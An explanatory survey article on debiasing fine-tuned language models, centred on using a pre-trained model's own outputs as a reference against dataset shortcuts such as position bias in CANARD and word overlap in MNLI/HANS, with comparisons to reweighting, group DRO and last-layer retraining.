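# Removing dataset bias using a pre-trained model's own outputs as the reference

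## The problem of a biased training set with no record of the bias

Language models are usually trained for a particular task in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model general ability, and fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of the task, each an input paired with its correct answer. The fine-tuning set often has a dataset bias, which is a pattern that predicts the answers in that set but is not part of the task. A model that learns the pattern does well on other data built the same way and poorly on data that isn't. Most remedies require someone to identify the pattern or supply examples without it. A more recent approach requires neither, and instead uses the model's outputs from before fine-tuning as a second, weaker set of training targets, on the assumption that those outputs depend less on the pattern.

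In conversational question answering, a user asks several questions in a row about one document. The answer to the next question is often in the same sentence as the last answer, or in the sentence after it. In *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case of this from CANARD, a collection of such conversations about Wikipedia articles, by choosing 500 training questions that all had their answers in one of those two places. They then fine-tuned FlanT5-large, a model already trained to follow instructions, and scored it by ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one. Fine-tuning raised the score from 34.0 to 67.5 on test questions with answers in those two places, but only from 17.3 to 20.8 on test questions with answers elsewhere.

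Had the model mainly learned to read the passages better, or to phrase answers the way CANARD does, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. It seems mostly to have learned where to look. (The untuned model was already weaker on the second group, either because those questions are harder or because it too leaned on position, so the figure to watch is the difference between the two gains.)

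One test conversation is about the baseball manager Cito Gaston. The first answer comes from the fourth sentence of the passage. The user then asks what else Gaston did, and the correct answer, that he worked with players individually as a hitting instructor, is in the first sentence. The fine-tuned model instead chose the fifth sentence, which says he was the first African-American manager to win a World Series. A reader might also accept that answer because the question is so vague, which is a reason to rely more on the average results than on this example.

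### Shortcuts and losses

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from dataset bias. Here, the shortcut is to take the answer from the same sentence as the previous answer, or from the next sentence. An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut gives the right answer and bias-conflicting if it doesn't.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset as biased when some attribute other than the label nearly determines the label, so that the conditional entropy H(label | attribute), the uncertainty left about the label once the attribute is known, is close to zero. Its standard example is a set of handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always has its own colour. If zeros are usually red, a red zero is bias-aligned and a green zero is bias-conflicting. A network trained on digits with 99% bias-aligned examples scored 50.34% on a test set where colour and digit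 were unrelated, against 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased colours. The bias did almost no harm when the task was to predict colour and the digit was the misleading attribute, with accuracy at 99.97%. These results suggest that a bias does damage when it is easier to learn than the task.

Training favours the shortcut because of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. For an answer of several words, the losses of the successive words add up. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, and a rule that works on 99% of them lowers it almost as well as real skill does. In the CANARD case the rule works on all 500 examples, so the loss never penalises it.

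A second quantity, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers, KL(P‖Q) is the sum, over the answers, of P × log(P/Q). Suppose an untuned model divides its probability evenly between two sentences, while the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 with the untuned model as P and 0.37 with the tuned model as P, so the order matters. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. When P puts all its probability on one answer, the sum reduces to −log of the probability that Q gives that answer, which is cross-entropy again. Training on a label is therefore the same kind of operation as training to match another model's probabilities, but with a different target.

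### What the usual remedies need

The most direct remedies start from a known bias. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on question-answering data in which the answer always lay in the sentence at the same position in every passage. It scored 37.48%. They then paired BERT during training with a crude predictor that used only the frequency of answers at each position. Because this predictor already accounted for position, BERT gained little by learning position too, and the score rose to 81.64%.

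That is a large recovery, but it depends on someone knowing that position causes the bias, deciding how to measure it, and being able to compute it. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) measures relative position in words, from the answer to the nearest word that the question and the passage share. Liu and colleagues count sentences from the previous answer. Correcting for one of these biases may not correct for the other. Liu and colleagues also object that the technique suits tasks in which the model selects a span of text, but transfers badly to models that write their answers freely, because the space of possible outputs is too large for a bias predictor to cover.

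Other remedies need group labels, which record both the right answer and the value of the misleading attribute for each training example. The common test case is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The combinations of bird and background make four groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report in *Just Train Twice* that plain training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on the worst group, waterbirds on land, and that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%. Group labels take extra work to produce. For a classifier of toxic comments, for example, somebody must mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

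A small unbiased labelled set can replace full annotation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the final layer of a biased network, using held-out data with equal numbers from each group. They reason that the network has learned the useful features along with the misleading ones but weighs them badly. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested this on medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to the misleading features. Building the balanced set also requires the same knowledge of the bias as full annotation.

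### Training away from a biased model

An older line of work, called failure-based debiasing, tries to do without bias annotations. It deliberately trains a biased model, notes which training examples that model gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first checked that a model learns shortcuts early in training. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a number to 30% of the examples in MNLI, a large dataset for this task, and in most of those examples the number indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right on 100% of test examples where the number indicated the correct label and on almost none where it indicated a wrong one.

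One method trains a copy of the main model on very little data, 2,000 examples for MNLI and 500 for an easier task, and then runs it on the rest. If this shallow model gives the correct label a probability p, the example gets a weight of 1 − p in the main training. An example that the shallow model labels correctly with high confidence (p = 0.95) gets a weight of 0.05, and one that it gets badly wrong (p = 0.1) gets 0.9. On HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, this weighting raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6%. The same weighting with the bias known in advance gave 69.2%.

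Not knowing the bias even helped on other inference datasets. When Utama and colleagues trained models specifically against the HANS shortcut, those models did slightly worse than plain BERT on two of four such datasets, while models from the general procedure improved on all four. The gains on challenge sets mostly came with lower accuracy on ordinary data, because the procedure discounts so many examples. Gradually restoring the discounted examples during training recovers some of that accuracy, but restoring them fully by the end makes the model rely on the shortcut again.

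An even simpler method, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, and trains again with each of those repeated many times. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, closing most of the gap to group DRO. The list of mistakes included 87.5% of the worst group, but only 19.1% of the list belonged to that group (against 1.2% of the training data). *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes the list more precise for models that handle images and text together. It removes the part of each image's representation that matches the class names, which leaves the biased model little but the background to rely on. In its experiments, this raised the worst group's share of the flagged examples from 24.1% to 44.3%.

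Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues used group labels on a validation set to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the 86.7% fell to 62.5%. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) showed that the biased model eventually memorises the bias-conflicting examples too, so its mistakes no longer identify them. Stopping training at the right moment normally requires a validation set with information about the bias. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that the easy feature is the misleading one, since the easy feature is the right one if the task changes from naming digits to naming colours.

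Reweighting only changes how much each training example counts, and all 500 CANARD questions are bias-aligned, so there are no bias-conflicting examples to upweight. Any questions that a biased model gets wrong are hard for some other reason. Liu and colleagues skewed two inference datasets in a similar way and tested a method that gives hard examples more weight. It scored 87.0% and 89.7% on bias-conflicting test examples, compared with 88.0% and 89.8% for plain fine-tuning.

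The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "be different" supervision for training a model to differ from a biased one. The approach that uses a model's own earlier outputs also involves a second model, the reference model, but trains the main model to stay close to it. The reference model is the model as it was before fine-tuning on the biased data. SOD, the method of Liu and colleagues, has the reference model answer the training inputs and gives those answers a small share of the training loss. The reference model never trained on the 500 skewed questions, so its answers can come from parts of the passage that no task label points to. Reweighting the labels cannot supply such answers. The approach has its own assumption, which is that the untuned model relies on the shortcut less than the tuned one would and is right often enough to be worth imitating.

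### Asking a language model to find the bias

A third approach uses a language model to search for the bias. *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of inputs that the model represents almost identically although their correct answers differ. What the two inputs share cannot determine the answer, so it may be the bias. The method groups these pairs, has GPT-4 describe each group's common pattern, and adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the pattern is irrelevant. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns found in this way to change the training data. A language model rewrites examples until each answer is about equally common with and without the pattern, so that the pattern no longer helps predict the answer, and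 ordinary fine-tuning follows. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the HANS score from 69.4% to 72.3% and lowered the MNLI score by half a point. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the language model writes each suspected shortcut as a small executable test. Edits that remove the feature then show whether the classifier depends on it, and the confirmed tests serve as group labels for last-layer retraining, which raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related search only to detect biases, and found, among others, an effect of Spanish fluency in automated decisions about people. The great advantage of these methods is that a person can read and dispute the biases they find. However, they only work for patterns that can be expressed in words or code, and the first two need tasks with definite answers to compare,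 which is why Sun and colleagues excluded open-ended dialogue from their procedure.

| Approach | What it needs besides task labels | Does it need bias-conflicting examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Known bias (Ko and colleagues) | A description of the bias exact enough to compute | No |
| Group labels (group DRO) | The misleading attribute, marked on every training example | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | A held-out set with balanced groups | Yes, in the held-out set |
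| Failure-based debiasing (Utama and colleagues; Just Train Twice) | A deliberately biased model; for Just Train Twice, also group labels for validation | Yes |
| Discovery by a language model (Du and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Ravuru and Srivastava) | A model able to identify and express the bias | Yes, to detect it; rewriting can then add more |
| Reference model (Liu and colleagues) | The model from before fine-tuning | No |

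### What "unlabelled" means

The literature uses "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" loosely, which can mislead. Hu and colleagues call debiasing unsupervised when all the task labels are available but there is no bias annotation, meaning no label or rule identifying the shortcut feature or the examples that carry it. In *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) use a stricter setting. They train part of their system on examples that have neither a bias annotation nor a task label, before introducing any labels.

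SOD belongs with the looser usage, even though its title includes "self-supervised". Training uses the correct answer supplied with each of the 500 CANARD questions. The reference answers are "unsupervised" only in the sense that the reference model produced them without training on the task. The training data contain no bias annotations, and every correct answer is in one of the two favoured positions. Liu and colleagues knew about the bias and used that knowledge to select the training questions and divide the test set, but the training procedure does not use it.

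The labels are correct, so they don't reveal the bias. The validation set doesn't reveal it either, because its 250 questions have the same skew as the training questions. A developer who keeps the version of the model that scores best on them can't tell whether it reads better or has a stronger habit of looking for answers in adjacent text.

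## Evidence that models are less biased before fine-tuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested the same model on the same examples before and after fine-tuning. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that an untuned model relies less on shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues cite it as their reason for trusting a model's earlier outputs.

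### The same model before and after

The usual way to turn a model like BERT into a classifier is to add a final layer with random weights. Such a model can't do the task before fine-tuning, so there is no earlier performance to compare with the fine-tuned model's. Utama and colleagues avoided this by turning each example into a text with a missing word, which BERT and similar models learn to fill in during pre-training. For natural language inference, the text was the first sentence, a question mark, a blank and then the second sentence. The model's probabilities for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the blank served as its probabilities for entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), neutral and contradiction. This gives a zero-shot score, the score of a model with no training on the task.

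They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on between 16 and 512 examples per label, with five random samples of the data at each size. Each of their three tasks had a challenge set to test whether the model treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning. They used HANS for MNLI. They used PAWS for QQP, a dataset of Quora question pairs in which the task is to spot duplicates. In one PAWS pair, the first question asks who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama and the second swaps the two names. For SNLI, another inference dataset, they used the Scramble Test, which reverses comparisons such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man".

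| Task and challenge set | Ordinary test, zero-shot | Ordinary test, after 512 examples per label | Challenge set, zero-shot | Challenge set, after 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS (accuracy, %) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP and PAWS (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI and Scramble Test (accuracy, %) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |

Fine-tuning raised every score on the ordinary test sets and lowered every score on the challenge sets. The change was largest on the part of HANS where the second sentence rearranges words from the first. Accuracy there reached 100% on pairs where entailment was the right answer and fell below 10% on pairs where it was wrong.

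The wording of the prompt made little difference. With three other prompts, accuracy on HANS started between 61.3% and 62.0% and ended between 52.7% and 56.0%. The amount of data seems to matter more than the amount of training. When Utama and colleagues kept the data fixed and trained for longer, accuracy on the pairs that contradict the shortcut dropped almost immediately and then levelled off.

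McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give a likely reason. They counted the MNLI training pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. Of these pairs, 2,158 were labelled entailment and 261 were not, so a model that predicted entailment from this overlap alone would be right 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against this shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, which a model can learn to treat as a separate cue for contradiction.

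Full overlap is rare, however. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so Utama and colleagues' largest sample (1,536 pairs) would contain about eight full-overlap pairs that support the shortcut and one that contradicts it. The model probably learns the shortcut mostly from pairs that partly overlap.

McCoy and colleagues also argue that BERT's errors on HANS are due more to the training data than to the model. BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object, although it does well on other tests that require telling the two apart. Utama and colleagues similarly describe their result as forgetting, and found that penalizing changes to the pre-trained weights preserved some of the accuracy on HANS.

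### How a model that guesses would score

A model that can't do a task doesn't use the dataset's shortcut either, so poor ability can look like low bias. Challenge sets differ in how well they distinguish the two.

HANS has 30,000 pairs and covers three versions of the overlap shortcut. The second sentence may reuse words from the first in any order, repeat an unbroken stretch of it, or repeat a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. Each version has 5,000 entailment pairs and 5,000 non-entailment pairs, which makes six subsets. The three non-entailment subsets are bias-conflicting, and reports of robustness often focus on them. The overall score is the average of the accuracies on the entailment and non-entailment halves.

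More recent fine-tuned models show why both halves matter. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both then scored 92% or more on MNLI itself. The table compares the models' HANS results with the scores some simple strategies would get.

| Model or strategy | Entailment half (%) | Non-entailment half (%) | Overall (%) |
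|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pick one of MNLI's three labels at random | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |

Guessing randomly among the three labels scores 67% on the non-entailment half, because neutral and contradiction both count as "non-entailment" there. The fine-tuned Llama model scores only 39.2%, although it is clearly better at the task. Someone who looked only at this half could conclude that fine-tuning had destroyed the model's robustness, when it had replaced guessing with a mixture of skill and reliance on a shortcut. Utama and colleagues' scoring makes the problem worse because it adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction. A model that divides its probability evenly among the three labels would then always answer "non-entailment"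 and score 100% on that half.

The overall score is a better measure of skill. It can exceed 50% only if the model answers "entailment" more often when that is right than when it is wrong. The difference between the scores on the two halves shows how strongly the model favours one answer.

RoBERTa-large passes this test, with a zero-shot score of 62.6% on HANS. After adjusting for chance, it was also about as good at HANS as at ordinary inference before fine-tuning. Its 51.1% on MNLI, where a guess is right about a third of the time, is 27% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Its 62.6% on HANS, where a guess is right half the time, is 25% of the way. Fine-tuning raised the MNLI figure to 76% but lowered the HANS figure to 10%. The model may still have the underlying ability, since a strong enough bias towards answering "entailment" would hide it.

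The evidence is weaker for smaller models. Zero-shot accuracy on HANS was 58.1% for RoBERTa-base, 55.4% for BERT-large and 55.9% for BERT-base, and all three fell to about 50% after fine-tuning. On the Scramble Test, BERT-base scored 49.9% before fine-tuning, so it showed no sign of skill that fine-tuning could damage. The PAWS results are also harder to interpret because a guessing model's F1 depends on how many duplicates the test contains. F1 combines the share of real duplicates the model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are correct.

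*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that even RoBERTa-large reaches only 49.7% accuracy on SNLI before fine-tuning, although it reads both sentences. A small model trained on SNLI without the first sentence of each pair reaches 61.6%, using only patterns in how people worded the second. RoBERTa-large had not been trained on SNLI and so had not learned those patterns there. Its low score therefore isn't evidence of bias, but about half of its answers would be wrong if used as training targets.

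A more direct measure would change only the shortcut in an example. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a text so that only the suspected cue changes, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and then compare the classifier's predictions. For a classifier with two labels, their theory splits the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), into one term for the relevant content and another for the cue. The cue term is the logarithm of how many times more common the cue is under one label than under the other in the training data. If the cue appears in 80% of the examples with one label and 20% of those with the other, the term is log 4, or 1.39, which is enough to move a prediction from 50% to 80%.

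Comparing two versions of the same text cancels the content term, so differences in difficulty between examples don't affect the result. Running this comparison before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the cue's influence came from fine-tuning. A model that was only guessing would also show no effect, so the test needs to measure accuracy as well. The shortcut also has to be known in advance.

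### Position in the passage

Liu and colleagues cite Utama and colleagues for the claim that pre-trained models are more robust to position bias, but Utama and colleagues studied shared words. Liu and colleagues treat cues from particular words as a kind of position bias, since such a word in the second sentence always comes after the label "Hypothesis:" in the prompt. This uses the term loosely, because a model could be insensitive to shared words and still prefer the start of a document.

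They also measured the effect of position on CANARD by scoring FlanT5-large at each relative position from −2 (two sentences before the previous answer) to 4. The untuned model's ROUGE-L stayed between about 20 and 40 at almost every position, while fine-tuning raised it mostly near the previous answer. They calculated that 80% of the improvement came from fitting positions 0 to 2.

The pattern fits their explanation, but the 80% figure is less clear evidence than it seems. The untuned model's scores ranged from 20 to 40, so it did up to twice as well at some positions as at others. The 80% also depends on how common each position is. Positions 0 and 1 account for 3,460 of the 5,900 questions in their test set, or 59%. If the calculation weights every question equally, an equal gain at every position would put more than half of the total gain in the favoured range.

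In their main results, Liu and colleagues report FlanT5-large's scores before and after plain fine-tuning on ten combinations of task and dataset, with separate scores for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test examples. Fine-tuning widened the gap between the two groups in eight of the ten. The gap grew from 4.1 to 55.0 points on Mutual, where the model picks a reply from four candidates, and from 15.1 to 31.3 points on Newsroom, a collection of news articles with summaries. On SNLI, the model did slightly better on the bias-conflicting examples before fine-tuning (79.0% against 77.5%) and better on the bias-aligned examples afterward.

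The two exceptions were Doc2dial, a set of conversations about documents, and CNN/DM, another set of news summaries. Fine-tuning on skewed data barely changed the gap on CNN/DM, from 10.7 to 10.1 points. On Doc2dial, it shrank the gap from 10.2 to 2.7 points by raising the bias-conflicting score from 13.7 to 36.0.

Some of the small gaps before fine-tuning may also arise because the model does the task poorly. When the task was to write questions about the documents in CoQAR, another conversational dataset, the untuned model scored 16.0 on the bias-aligned examples and 17.0 on the others. These scores are close, but both are very low.

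### Shortcuts in question answering

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of shortcuts on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are short spans of a Wikipedia passage. They examined seven features that can mislead a model, including the answer's position in the passage, its length, and its distance from words that also appear in the question. For each feature, they split the SQuAD validation questions into an easier and a harder group and compared the share of exactly correct answers in each. They repeated this on 100 random samples and counted only the part of the difference that exceeded normal variation.

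Some questions are harder for everyone, so a gap between the groups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. SQuAD's validation set has answers from three people for each question, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gap for humans. The human gap was considerable only for answer length.

They compared five models fine-tuned on SQuAD with two that were not separately fine-tuned for it, T0 and Flan-T5. On average, Flan-T5's gaps were almost as small as the human gaps. T0's were larger than those of the models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

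This supports SOD in particular, since its reference model is FlanT5-large. It is much weaker evidence for the general assumption, because Flan-T5 had already trained on SQuAD as one of more than 1,800 tasks. T0's training left out SQuAD, so T0 is the better example of a model before fine-tuning, and it did worse than Flan-T5. If a lack of training on the biased dataset were enough to prevent shortcuts, T0 should have done better. The breadth of Flan-T5's training may explain its result, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that.

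T0 may have learned its shortcuts from other datasets. In a follow-up, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained a separate RoBERTa-large model on each of six question-answering datasets and tested each model for shortcuts known from SQuAD. When the shortcuts didn't apply, accuracy dropped by about 3% on average for the model trained on SQuAD, but by 15% for the one trained on TriviaQA and 16% for the one trained on SearchQA. An instruction-tuned reference model could therefore rely on a dataset's shortcuts without having seen that dataset, if its earlier training included similar datasets.

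Mikula and colleagues also warn that a gap can shrink just because a model gets worse on the easier group, so they report accuracy on the harder group alongside every gap. This is a sensible rule for judging reference models too.

### How much comes from the fine-tuning data

If a classifier's bias comes mainly from its fine-tuning data, the pre-trained model should be a better reference. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) tested this for social bias. They fine-tuned BERT-base to predict people's occupations from online biographies and to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For occupations, they measured bias by comparing how often the classifier was right about biographies that used "she" and those that used "he".

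Adding random noise to BERT's pre-trained word representations left the classifier's bias almost unchanged. A regression predicted the bias for each occupation from two quantities: BERT's association between the occupation and each pronoun before fine-tuning, and the share of "she" biographies for that occupation in the fine-tuning data. The share of "she" biographies had the larger effect, and the toxicity task gave a similar result.

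Balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies did not reduce the bias, but removing the 75 words that BERT represents as most similar to the pronouns did. The pronoun imbalance was apparently a proxy for many smaller differences in wording, so someone who knew only about the pronouns would have corrected the wrong thing. This supports using a method that doesn't need a description of the bias.

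The study provides less evidence about shortcuts such as position. It also didn't measure how biased BERT would be at these tasks without fine-tuning. Some of the associations in the toxicity classifier came from pre-training.

*Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation, compares training all the weights of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with training only a final layer. On one dataset, removing a shortcut feature changed 11% of the fully trained Qwen model's answers, but none when only the final layer was trained. This fits the idea that larger changes to the pre-trained weights let a model rely more on shortcuts, although most of the other effects were close to zero under both kinds of training.

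However, longer fine-tuning can also reduce bias. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its results on HANS. Utama and colleagues found no such recovery, but they trained on at most 512 examples per label. A model trained on all of MNLI for many passes may eventually learn from the rare pairs that contradict the shortcut.

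### Larger and more recent models

The clearest before-and-after results come from RoBERTa-large and FlanT5-large, which are small by current standards. Studies of larger models tend to test them only before or only after fine-tuning. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, all without instruction tuning. Their zero-shot scores on MNLI, SNLI and HANS were poor at every size. Adding one worked example to the prompt helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples.

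Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested it during training with four worked examples in the prompt. It never scored above chance on MNLI, SNLI or HANS. These results give no evidence that the model relied on the overlap shortcut, but its answers would be useless as a training signal.

Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on HANS without examples or fine-tuning in the study by Madaan and colleagues, and reached 69.6% after fine-tuning on MNLI in the one by Gao and colleagues. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning seems to have raised this model's overall score on HANS, whereas it lowered RoBERTa-large's. The fine-tuned Llama model still wrongly answered "entailment" on 61% of the non-entailment pairs. Neither study shows how often the untuned model makes that mistake, because Madaan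 and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and Gao and colleagues tested the model only after fine-tuning.

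## Where the pre-trained model is itself biased

A reference model may lack the dataset's bias, share it, or have a different one. This matters in the CANARD experiment, where all 500 training labels point to the sentence containing the previous answer or the one after it. On this task, SOD assigns 90% of the training loss to those labels and 10% to the reference answers.

If the reference has no preference for those two places, some of its answers will come from elsewhere in the passage. Suppose 59% of its answers fall in those two places, the same share as for correct answers in the test set. The two places then get about 96% of the total weight instead of 100%. This small change is the only thing in the training data that contradicts the shortcut.

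If the pre-trained model shares the dataset's preference, its answers come from the same places as the labels and the weight stays close to 100%. The method then doesn't reduce the bias, and it may do harm because the model's answers are wrong more often than the labels.

A bias in the reference model is harder to detect when it differs from the bias in the dataset. If the reference model favors the opening of the passage, using its answers would weaken the trained model's tendency to choose text next to the previous answer, but would teach it to choose text from the opening. This could look like an improvement on a test set divided only by distance from the previous answer, because the opening is often far from that answer.

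### Position bias in base models

Liu and colleagues attribute the low position bias of pre-trained models to randomness in how these models use knowledge during pre-training. They cite *Lost in the Middle* (2023) as evidence of position bias in fine-tuned models, but that paper also found position bias in base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

The main experiment in "Lost in the Middle" gives a model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer, and varies that document's position. Both MPT-30B and its instruction-tuned version did best when the document was at the start or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. Accuracy differed by nearly 10 percentage points between the best and worst positions for the base model, and by about 4 for the tuned one. The tuned model was also more accurate at every position. With Llama-2, size mattered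 more than tuning. With or without tuning, the 7-billion-parameter models were biased only toward the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were biased toward both ends.

The earliest version of a model, then, isn't always the least biased. For MPT-30B, the tuned version would be the better reference. This is consistent with the evidence that fine-tuning on one skewed dataset adds bias, because instruction tuning uses many varied datasets.

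Some of this bias may exist before any training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyses decoder-only models, the most common type of language model, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. With random weights, a token draws about equally on all of these. In a three-token input, the last token is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. After two layers, it is 61% the first token, 28% the second and 11% the third, because the first token also reaches it through the other two. For long inputs and H layers, the influence on the last token of a token a fraction x of the way through the input is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1). This is flat for one layer and increasingly favours the start as layers are added.

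Residual connections carry each token's content past a layer unmixed, which favours the end of the sequence instead. If every layer in the three-token example passes half of its input through this way, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, with the middle token lowest.

Chowdhury found the predicted shape almost exactly in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The pre-trained version had the same general shape, with sharp peaks at document boundaries. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to each input token affects the model's final internal state, and does not claim that this directly measures how well a model finds information, or that training can't overcome the pattern.

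Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a different paper called *Lost in the Middle*, emphasise the kind of recall that the training data require. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first items, and models that had to recall only the last few favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle items worst. The preference for the start seems to occur only in models that read in one direction, because a T5 model trained to recall the whole list was about equally likely to begin anywhere.

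This result favours SOD, whose reference model, FlanT5-large, has the T5 design. Its encoder reads the input in both directions, so Chowdhury's argument about the start of the input doesn't apply to it. *Lost in the Middle* also tested two larger models with this kind of encoder. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant information when inputs were within the 2,048-token length used in training. With longer inputs, it also did worse when that information was in the middle. Flan-T5-XXL showed a similar trend. It was trained on inputs of 512 tokens, and many news articles are longer than this.

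Position bias could also come from the text a model is trained on. News reports put the main facts first, and Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of the sentences selected for news summaries come from the opening. A model trained on such text could favour openings whatever its design. The reference would then share the dataset's bias in news summarisation, but its bias would differ from the dataset's in CANARD, where the shortcut depends on the previous answer.

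The examples Liu and colleagues print don't show which of these is true. In one CANARD passage, about the cricketer Gautam Gambhir, the dataset's question is about the fifth sentence, which comes right after the sentence containing the previous answer. The untuned model's two questions are about the first and second sentences. Liu and colleagues present this as variety, but a preference for the start of the passage would look the same.

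### Preferred answers

A zero-shot classifier usually compares the probabilities that a model gives to a few label words, such as "positive" and "negative". Because the model was pre-trained to predict the next word, common words tend to start with higher probabilities. Suppose a model gives "positive" three times the probability of "negative" before it processes a negative film review, and the review doubles the odds of "negative". The odds are then 3 to 2 in favour of "positive", so the model gives the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

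*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of preference in Llama-2 7B. It calculated how strongly some of the model's internal components favour each label word regardless of the input, and compared the results with the model's zero-shot answers on film reviews. The components favoured "positive" over "negative", and the model answered "positive" more often. The preference for "good" over "bad" was stronger, and so was the imbalance in the answers. With "satisfied" and "disappointed" as the labels, the preference reversed, favouring "disappointed". A developer could therefore reverse a reference model's bias just by renaming the classes.

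The frequency of label words in pre-training text matters more when there are many labels. In *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) had Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model, score tweets for 11 emotions. It scored "anger" and "joy" much higher than "pessimism" and "anticipation", a gap they attribute to word frequency. For "anticipation" and "trust", the scores were nearly the same whether or not the tweet expressed the emotion. Both problems mostly disappeared when the only labels were "positive" and "negative".

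A common but unreliable remedy is to measure the model's bias on an input with no content, such as "N/A" or random words, and correct for it. On the same emotion task with a smaller Gemma model, one such correction lowered the F1 score from 59.3 to 42.4, while another raised it to 65.4.

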